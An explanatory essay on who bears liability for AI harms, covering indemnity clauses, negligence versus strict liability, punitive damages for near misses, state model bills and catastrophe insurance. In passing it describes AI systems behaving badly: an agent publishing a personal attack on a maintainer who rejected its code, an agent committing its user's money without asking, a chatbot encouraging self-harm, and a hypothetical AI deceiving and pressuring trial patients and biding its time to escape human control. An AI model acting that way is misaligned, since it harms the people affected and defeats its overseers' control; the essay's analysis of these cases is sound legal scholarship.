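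Suppose the software company paid the developer $2 million in the past year and the developer has just paid the victims $62.5 million. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer could demand that money from the software company, because the claim related to the software company's application. If a court agreed, a company with 30% of the fault would bear the entire $100 million. The software company's contract claim against the developer would be capped at $2 million. The developer might also argue that this cap applies to contribution, so that a deployer that had paid all the victims could not recover the developer's half.

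The software company would have some defenses. Courts often require very clear wording before they let a company make someone else pay for its own negligence. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower than OpenAI's and excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own willful misconduct or violations of law. Under Anthropic's terms, the parties might also dispute whether an intruder with a stolen password counts as one of the customer's "users."

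These contract terms don't limit what the poisoned resident can recover from the developer, because the resident never agreed to a cap, an arbitration clause or an "as is" disclaimer. An indemnity only determines who reimburses the developer afterward, and it is worth no more than the software company's assets and insurance.

Some customers get better terms. The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government approved for federal buyers in April 2026 does not require the customer to indemnify OpenAI, and its liability cap does not apply to injury or death caused by negligence. The lack of an indemnity is weak evidence of bargaining power, because federal law generally bars agencies from promising open-ended indemnities, but it shows that OpenAI can sell its service without that promise.

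### Small deployers and the cheapest precaution

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that developers use indemnity contracts to push liability onto startups and smaller firms, which have "little ability to test or fix the underlying model." Its model bill, published in July 2026, would void any contract that forces another party to indemnify a frontier developer. It would also exempt deployers and end users from the bill's new liability for catastrophic harm.

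The deployer, however, controls the setting in which the model is used. A developer that sells one model to thousands of customers may not know that one of them, a software company, has connected it to pump controllers. The software company knows this, decides who gets an account and what the assistant can access, and is better placed to notice a maintenance engineer logging in from an unfamiliar country. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend this reasoning to people who use its agents. Because these users decide what access and authority an agent has, the terms make them responsible for supervising it and for what it does on their behalf.

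Both sides are relying, perhaps without meaning to, on an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous. He argued that the law should place a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive one. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test so that a court need not work out the right precaution itself. It could instead ask who was in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison.

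Who should bear responsibility can depend on the number of deployers. Suppose the deployer, a software company, could have stopped an intruder with a $50,000 login system, while the developer could have blocked dangerous pump commands with a $3 million safeguard in the model. For this one product, the login system is far cheaper. But if 100 companies sell similar products, their login systems cost $5 million in total, so the developer's safeguard is cheaper if it works equally well. A court that considers only the accident before it will tend to hold the deployer responsible.

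The best argument for leaving indemnities alone is that the companies could work out which of them can prevent the harm at the lowest cost and write the contract accordingly. I doubt that standard terms work this way, because a small deployer can't inspect the model or negotiate the clause. A developer that can pass on its losses also has less reason to pay for its own safeguards. If the deployer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay what a court awards, the developer regains that incentive only because victims can still sue the developer directly.

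The principle also works badly when preventing an accident takes two precautions. If the deployer bears the whole loss because fixing its login system would have cost less than fixing the model, the developer has no reason to fix the model, even if both fixes were worth their cost. Dividing the loss by fault avoids that problem, but a jury must then assign percentages of fault to two very different failures.

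### Modified, downloadable and stolen models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A company can do it to teach a model the vocabulary of insurance claims, or to remove its refusals. If the modified model harms someone, the original developer will argue that another company changed the product. This is a serious defense because product liability has traditionally covered goods that reach the user without substantial change. The defense is weaker in a negligence claim if the developer could foresee the change, and a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service would struggle to deny that it could. If the fine-tuning happens on the developer's own servers, the developer can also test the modified model before anyone uses it.

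A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up control of the model and can't recall the copies. There will probably be no solvent deployer to share the damages either. Suppose an attacker removes the model's safeguards and causes a $100 million loss, and a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and 70% to the attacker, who cannot pay. The developer owes $30 million under several-only liability and $100 million under the full joint and several rule. The choice of rule therefore matters more here than in an ordinary dispute between two businesses.

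Releasing a model's weights also makes the least-cost avoider harder to identify. Before release, only the developer can test how easily someone could remove the safeguards, or decide to keep the weights private. After release, precautions are up to whoever modifies or runs a copy. The Future of Life Institute proposes that a developer that releases weights be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment or modified version. If several frontier developers had worked on the model in turn, they would be jointly and severally liable and would divide the cost by how much each contributed to the harm. Unlike under proposals to pool losses across the industry, a developer with no part in the model would owe nothing.

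Because of the bill's exemptions, a startup that deliberately removed a model's safeguards might escape the new liability while the original developer paid. The startup would still face negligence and product liability claims, which the bill leaves in place, but the victims would have to prove them.

Responsibility is in one respect easier to assign when weights are stolen, because deployers and honest users have no part in guarding the developer's servers. Of the parties a victim could find, the developer is plainly the one that could prevent the theft at the lowest cost. A customer contract is also unlikely to shift the loss. The victim would still have to prove that reasonable security would have stopped the thief, which may be impossible if the thief was a foreign intelligence service. The institute's summary of its bill has a rule for weights that a developer releases, but none specifically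 for stolen weights.

### Agents that act over long periods

An AI agent may work for days on one instruction, taking steps that neither the user nor the developer chose. Yao proposes that courts examine the agent's log, find the step that caused the harm, and ask how it related to the human's plan. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described shared activity as people fitting their plans together and responding to each other. Yao worries that users treat agents as if they worked this way and stop checking them, but doesn't claim that agents really do.

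A court would first look in the log for a goal set by a human and a chain of subgoals or tool calls connecting it to the harmful step. It would then check whether the agent had permission for the step and whether it had asked for confirmation before doing anything high-risk, such as spending money or affecting a third party. The court would use the answers to classify the step under one of several familiar legal relationships.

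If the human directed every step, the agent was a tool, and ordinary product and warning rules apply. If the human set the goal and the agent chose the means, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. This comparison would apply to the man whose agent bought a Davos sponsorship while he slept. The developer or deployer that let the agent make such a commitment without asking would be mainly responsible, unless the man had knowingly authorized it to pay.

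Sometimes a human acts on the agent's advice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Yao, the developer might share liability if the interface had presented the citations as real, but lawyers who ignored a clear warning would be mainly at fault.

The last possibility is that the agent replaced the human's goal with another, as when a companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm unprompted. Employers are not liable for harm an employee causes after abandoning work for a private errand, which the law calls a frolic. Yao would likewise release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

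One incident can involve several of these relationships. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and had not read the post before it went up. The attack was arguably a departure by the agent from the operator's plan. Yao would therefore ask how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent, and whether the agent's maker should have required a review before publication.

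Yao derives a standard of care for developers from these cases. An agent should ask before high-risk actions, show how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A single permission screen at setup would not be enough for an agent that runs for weeks. If logs are missing, a court could hold that against whichever company controlled the logging, so companies would gain less from keeping poor records.

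The contractor comparison is incomplete, though, because a victim can't sue software as they could a human contractor. Another party must bear the loss, but Yao often names "the developer or deployer" together and gives courts little help in dividing liability between them. Strict liability for a drifting agent also assumes that the agent is a product, which many courts have not accepted. And the framework adds little in the water case, where a criminal directed the harmful work.

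In the Davos case, the least-cost avoider principle gives much the same result, because building in a spending limit is easier than having every user stay awake to watch. The two approaches give different results when an agent drifts badly but the user could have stopped it with a click. Yao's frolic rule frees that user of all responsibility, while Calabresi's principle could leave the user with the loss. The result under Calabresi's principle would also depend on whether the user had seen a clear warning, since a person who doesn't know that the agent has changed course can't easily stop it.

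## Should developers pay only when careless, or for every catastrophe their models cause?

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when a developer takes every precaution its competitors take and its model still causes a disaster. The victims might get nothing under negligence, but the developer would have to pay under strict liability. Weil favors strict liability for this reason. Ramakrishnan defends negligence because he expects strict liability to discourage developers from offering useful capabilities. But he doubts that lawsuits under either standard can control the most serious risks, and he wants regulation that applies before a model hurts anyone.

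### When the usual precautions fail

Suppose a developer does all the standard testing and safety training before releasing a model, and a criminal then tricks the model into running a huge internet scam. Weil thinks a negligence claim would probably fail, even if the engineers knew that their safeguards were unlikely to hold. The victims would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and there may not be one, because nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe.

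Weil argues that courts rarely ask questions like whether a developer should have released a model at all. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. A developer under strict liability has to ask such questions itself, because it expects to pay for the harm however careful it was.

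Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law can reach the decision to release. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He accepts that judges don't make motorists justify their trips, but he thinks this is because society tolerates ordinary driving. It does not similarly tolerate the release of a system that may do serious harm in ways its maker can't predict. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to foresee or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable care.

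The drug case is extreme, though, because a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take has no benefits to weigh against its dangers. A model that helps one attacker may also help millions of people with ordinary work. A jury could therefore decide that releasing it was reasonable, and the attacker's victims would bear the loss. Ramakrishnan has shown that courts can examine a release decision, but not that victims would often win.

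By his account, more legal scholars favor strict liability or some hybrid than favor negligence. The exceptions he cites include Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who value negligence for its flexibility, and Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi, who would hold AI developers to a professional standard of care like the one for doctors.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Strict liability has little effect on a developer's decisions about harm that would cost more than it could pay, and nobody could sue over human extinction. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages when a smaller incident reveals that a developer had risked a much larger one.

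Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures patients into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The patients can sue for their injuries. But a system willing to do this might have caused far more harm if it had behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. He would make the companies responsible pay for having taken that risk.

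Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each claimant's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages that the claimant receives.
- N is the expected loss from disasters too large for a court to compensate, which is their probability multiplied by their size.
- CP is the claimant's ordinary compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
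- EP measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve that risk, EP is 1. If they would cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

Suppose a release creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which makes N $1 billion. The developer can also expect two smaller incidents, each causing $50 million of compensable harm, so CP ÷ CT is one half. Precautions against either incident would reduce the risk of disaster equally, so EP ÷ EA is 1. The victims of each incident would receive $500 million in punitive damages on top of their $50 million in compensation. The developer would pay $1 billion in punitive damages in total, which equals the expected loss it had imposed on everyone else.

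If EP were 1 for one incident and 0.2 for the other, EA would be 0.6. Punitive damages would be about $833 million for the first incident's victims and $167 million for the second's.

Now suppose the developer writes a patch that prevents one of the two original incidents but doesn't reduce the risk of disaster. CT falls to $50 million, so the victims of the remaining incident would collect the entire $1 billion. The patch saves the developer only $50 million in compensation, whereas halving the chance of disaster would have saved it $500 million in punitive damages. Weil designed the formula to create this difference.

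The formula fails if the developer prevents both incidents, because there is no lawsuit and no award, even though the risk of disaster is as high as before. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that companies might eliminate warning incidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He said this was why the formula should give EP heavy weight, but EP has no effect unless someone sues.

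The proposal also depends on warning incidents being common. The example assumes 2,000 for every disaster. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts that punitive damages would then probably not deter the most extreme risks, and that the government might need to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

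Estimating N would be the hardest part of a trial. For each way a model might cause a disaster, evaluators would estimate the probability that the model is capable of it and the probability that a capable model would do it. The jury would then choose a figure that a reasonable person could have reached before the incident. These figures may vary enormously. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, and a one-in-a-billion chance is a loss of $80 million. Today's tests give a jury little basis for choosing between those probabilities.

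Existing law is another obstacle. Courts reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety, but the formula doesn't depend on how the developer behaved. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also said that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages exceeded single digits. The ratio in the example is ten to one, and it would be 500 to one if each incident had done only $1 million of harm. A legislature could drop the requirement of outrageous conduct but not the constitutional limit.

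Weil wants help from legislatures. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he discusses announcing strict liability and punitive damages before the first suitable case arises, so that developers can respond in time. He also discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall to claimants.

### The two model bills

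Neither of the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 draft bills for state legislatures includes Weil's formula. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare frontier development an abnormally dangerous activity, which courts have been reluctant to do. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would settle whether a model is a product.

| | Strict liability bill | Product liability bill |
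|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and also control a frontier model | Those that meet either condition |
| Harm that triggers liability | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Harm from a defective model, with no minimum size |
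| What victims must prove | The model caused the harm | The model was defective and caused the harm |
| Deployers | Exempt from the bill | Share liability if they helped cause the harm |
| Defenses restricted | The developer can't argue that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly | The same, and following regulations or industry practice is not enough by itself |
| Remedies | Individual and class suits for damages, state suits for penalties and court orders | The state's usual product liability remedies |

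Under the strict liability bill, a state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when the harm involves critical infrastructure. The bill would also override contracts that send victims to arbitration or limit what they can recover. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it.

The resident in the water case might be able to use this bill even though the attack killed nobody, because a water utility may count as critical infrastructure. The resident would no longer have to prove that anyone was careless. The bill gives the developer no defense based on a criminal's misuse of the model, but the developer could still argue that the intruder, not the model, caused the poisoning.

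The other thresholds create a sharp boundary. If an attack on something other than infrastructure killed 99 people, their families would have to prove negligence or a product defect to recover damages. If it killed 100, all the families could recover without proving either.

The bill does not cap damages. By contrast, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict liability up to a cap, following the rules for nuclear power. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters.

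The product liability bill is less strict than its name suggests, because whether a model counts as defective would depend largely on the developer's care. A court would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, how well the developer protected it against theft and misuse, and whether the testing before release was thorough and independent enough. Unlike in an ordinary negligence claim, though, a developer couldn't defeat the claim just by showing that it had followed the state of the art, which partly answers Weil's complaint about best practices.

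A developer could also escape liability by proving that someone else altered the model, that the alteration caused the harm, and that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen it. This defence would seldom help a developer that had published a model's weights, since it should expect people to remove the safeguards.

Neither bill clearly covers an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. The product liability bill does not specify whether it covers a model its developer is only testing. The strict liability bill applies to development and training, but a company whose systems an agent entered would have to show catastrophic harm.

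### Benefits the developer does not collect

Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model causes but earns only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to it. His example is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever a user used an answer to harm themselves, it would have a reason to make the model refuse such questions far too often.

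Suppose these answers produce $10 million of benefits, of which the developer collects $1 million, and cause $2 million of harm. The answers make society $8 million better off. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm and loses $1 million, so it stops providing them. Under negligence, it can continue as long as courts would consider the answers reasonable.

Weil has argued that strict liability would slow a developer down only when its expected liability approached the benefits, which is when society should want it to be cautious. That is true only if the developer and its paying customers receive most of the benefits. For benefits that go to other people, he proposes government subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision in a case like the dosage questions. The developer could take the money and still refuse to answer,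 because it would still lose $1 million on the answers. The government would need to pay for particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which would take great expertise to do well. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger, at least as a case against strict liability for every harm.

Strict liability could instead apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that courts would struggle to draw the boundary. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in software, sophisticated or simple, should too. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair the flaws. Once many models have it, releasing another one openly might help defenders more than attackers, and a rule that doesn't account for that benefit would discourage the release.

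The institute's strict liability bill mostly avoids this difficulty by making liability depend on the size of the harm. One dangerous answer about dosage would not trigger strict liability. But the bill adds up the deaths caused by all of a developer's models over 12 months. A medical assistant with tens of millions of users could plausibly contribute to 100 deaths a year through reasonable mistakes while saving many more people. The developer would owe damages for those deaths, with no reduction for the lives saved. Ramakrishnan's objection applies fully to that part of the bill, and a legislature could address it by counting only deaths from a single event. Suicides linked to chatbots would then stay under negligence and product liability law.

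Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes a broader objection in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. He expects different liability rules in different states to slow innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and he thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because norms for AI are still forming. He preferred a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that a moratorium could replace emerging forms of accountability with no regulation at all. The strict liability bill would spare most small companies because few of them use close to 10²⁶ operations in a training run.

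Nobody in this debate has measured how liability affects AI development. The closest evidence comes from vaccines, which, like AI, benefit many people besides the buyer. Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. He cites work that found more vaccines and more vaccine research after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability.

### Uncertain causes and unwelcome test results

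Weil argues that because AI models are opaque, it is very difficult to prove that a skipped safety test would have prevented an injury. Strict liability would remove the need for that proof. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the rules of proof when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims.

In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a court or jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. No one could prove that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court still held the shipowner liable for full damages.

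Judges tend to be lenient about causation when they are confident the defendant did something wrong. Claimants under strict liability do not have to show wrongdoing, so Ramakrishnan suspects judges might examine causation more strictly and dismiss more cases, though he calls this speculative. Strict liability would also not help the victims of a cyberattack show whose model the attackers used.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives a developer better incentives than strict liability when the damage would exceed its assets. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster. It can reduce the probability to 1% for $10 million, 0.5% for $50 million, or 0.1% for $200 million. Under strict liability, it can lose at most $5 billion, so moving from the cheapest program to the middle one costs an extra $40 million but reduces its expected liability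 by only $25 million. Under negligence, the middle program might free it from liability altogether, saving it $50 million in expected liability, so it would pay for that program. But it would not buy the $200 million program, even if courts considered anything less to be careless. That last step would prevent $800 million in expected damage for an extra $150 million. In this example, negligence therefore works better than strict liability but still doesn't lead the developer to choose the safest program.

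Under either standard, developers have a reason to avoid tests that could produce evidence against them. Under strict liability, evidence that a model can cause a certain kind of harm is especially useful to claimants, because they have little else to prove. Under negligence, evidence that the developer knew about a danger and ignored it matters more, though claimants seeking punitive damages would want it under strict liability too.

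Weil's formula could make the problem worse. If a developer's own evaluators put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000, a claimant can use that figure to estimate N. Weil tries to keep developers from benefiting from ignorance by having N also reflect what the defendant should have known, but a claimant will find it hard to prove what a test would have revealed if nobody ran it.

The institute's product liability bill offers a partial remedy. It would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. A court could hold missing records against the developer, and could also treat inadequate testing as a sign of a defect.

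### The case for regulation beforehand

Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about how much liability can do. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and said that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In his 2026 article, he writes that such capabilities are now emerging. He also worries that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

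Ramakrishnan considers several ways for legislatures to strengthen liability. A developer that injured someone could owe extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for the same failure. They could also be liable if the company had neglected a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster. The threat to their own money might influence executives even if their company could not pay for the damage. But he doubts that any of these changes would be enough without a legal duty to investigate.

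*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) disputes an earlier article by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that gave tort law a secondary role. Weil argues elsewhere that no regulator can write rules that would make frontier models safe, because the technical problems remain unsolved, and that developers know far more about their systems than officials do. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against a duty to investigate, since officials can require a company to look for dangers without knowing what it will find. The investigations would also produce the risk estimates needed to apply Weil's formula.

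Weil accepts that liability has limits. Developers will still underinvest in safety research that benefits their competitors as much as themselves. A developer that publishes its methods may lead other companies to rush out dangerous products, but the victims could not realistically sue that developer. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules.

Some members of Congress want new liability rules too. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026 to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want both makers and users to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. A Senate draft from September comes closer to Ramakrishnan's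 position. Its negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop unsafe releases, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could include either of the institute's bills if a state had enacted it.

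## Who pays when the damage exceeds what a developer owns?

Under any liability standard, a developer can't pay more than it owns. Victims bear the rest of the loss unless an insurer, other developers or the government covers it. A developer also has less reason to prevent losses it will never have to pay for. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $500 million of expected damage (half a percent of $100 billion), so for society it is well worth the cost. But a developer that can lose at most $20 billion reduces its own expected loss by only $100 million (half a percent of $20 billion), so it will not pay for the precaution even under strict liability. It would break even only if it had at least $40 billion to lose.

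Companies do seem to behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of the problem in polluting industries, as well as research in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes among drilling companies.

### How much could a frontier developer pay?

Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers, and considers which developers could survive a bill of that size. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many startups probably could not, because they own mostly software, know-how and brands, which creditors can't easily sell, and their staff can leave. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, since they might have been able to raise the money from investors.

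Those estimates date from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. A high valuation doesn't guarantee that a company could pay for the damage, because its shares would probably fall just when it needed to sell them. A catastrophe could also cost far more than $20 billion. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

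### What insurers will cover

Few insurance policies mentioned AI until recently. Trout found in late 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, partly because courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favor. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that insurers have since been adding AI exclusions to general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage, and to errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

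Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says in an interview that insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought separate AI policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). There is no common standard yet. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

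Exclusions affect victims as well as policyholders. If the software company in the water case had an exclusion in its policy, it would have only its own modest assets to pay the victims' claims against it and to indemnify the developer as promised.

Some insurers see a business opportunity in AI risk. Trout lists AI insurance products from the startups Armilla and Testudo, from the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re, and from Trout's own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These products cover small and medium-sized accidents involving customers. Another startup, Harbor, plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block their dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026).

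Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The last exclusion could rule out coverage for the attack on the water utility. Policies also limit the payment for any single error, however many people sue over it.

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is much smaller than the losses discussed in this section.

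*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government action to strengthen the AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses will adopt AI faster. More insurance would help pay victims, but it would not necessarily make developers more careful.

### When insurance makes a company safer

In principle, insurance can give the developer enough financial reason to take the precaution. Suppose the developer with $20 billion also has to carry $20 billion of insurance. If it takes the precaution, the insurer's expected loss falls by $100 million, and the insurer can reduce the premium by that amount. The developer then saves $200 million in total, exactly what the precaution costs. So even the largest policy the market might provide would only just make the precaution worth its cost, and only if the insurer could tell that the developer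 had taken it.

A legislature would have to make this insurance compulsory, because a company has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its mistakes, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

Insurers can improve safety only if something keeps developers from taking enough care on their own. Trout finds several such problems in frontier AI, but was surprised to conclude that the judgment-proof problem is not the most important one. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Developers fear losing customers to competitors if they divert resources to safety. Their safety research also helps those competitors, and an accident at one company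 would damage the reputation of all. Startup founders tend to be overconfident too. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would have no stake in which of them won the race, and it would benefit from safety research that any of them could use.

The insurer must then have the means and a reason to reduce the risk. The table compares Trout's main conditions with the current state of frontier AI.

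| Condition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A few large policies, so that close inspection is worth the expense | There are few developers, but no large catastrophe policies |
| A specialized insurer, preferably a mutual (one its policyholders own) | No such mutual for catastrophes |
| Little competition among insurers, so that rivals can't profit from one insurer's safety research | Would probably require government action |
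| Clear, stable and preferably strict liability | American law is unsettled and relies mainly on negligence |
| A recognized danger, even if its probability is uncertain | Experts have identified several dangers, but the technology changes quickly |
| Accidents rather than deliberate attacks | Criminal misuse is one of the main dangers |

The liability rule matters because an insurer can reduce its payments either by preventing harm or by helping its customers avoid blame. Trout cites research on cyber insurance that found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry might also resist better safety standards, because courts judge each company partly by what the others do.

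Insurers have a mixed record with rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that the insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated one in 20,000 years, and a 1992 study of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But before the September 11 attacks, insurers typically covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have recognized but do badly with ones they haven't thought of.

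Trout would require only the few leading developers to buy insurance against specified catastrophes, with limits of roughly $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failures, and developers could not satisfy the rule with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Trout would therefore have the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers didn't.

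A $2 billion policy, however, would give the developer little financial incentive to be careful. In the example, the $200 million precaution would reduce the insurer's expected loss by only $10 million, so a lower premium could not persuade the developer to pay for it. The insurer would have to refuse cover unless the developer took the precaution. That would work if the law barred uninsured development and no other insurer would accept the developer, but the insurer would then have much the same power as a licensing agency.

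An insurer would also need to know which precautions to demand. Cyber insurers often require measures such as multi-factor authentication, but Hinton's article reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Drawing on the experience of cyber insurance, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safer developer from a riskier one. Trout accepts that this would be hard, but argues that even crude premiums based on the scale of a developer's operations would discourage it from deploying models too widely. The case for mandatory insurance rests on economic theory and on other industries, since nobody has tried it with frontier AI.

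### The nuclear comparison

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear power plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's liability and divides payment for damage into layers. The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

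| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount or source |

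In return for the limit, reactor owners take on all liability to the public and give up most legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the whole second layer could take more than six years.

No accident has required the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Supporters of the act see this as proof that it pays victims reliably, while critics call the liability limit a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be about $48 billion.

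The nuclear scheme would be hard to copy for AI. Ninety-five reactors share the second layer, but if only five developers shared it, each would owe $3 billion. Insurance would also cost more. A single-reactor site pays about $1.1 million a year on average for its $500 million policy. At the rates Trout expects, the same cover would cost an AI developer $30 million to $50 million a year.

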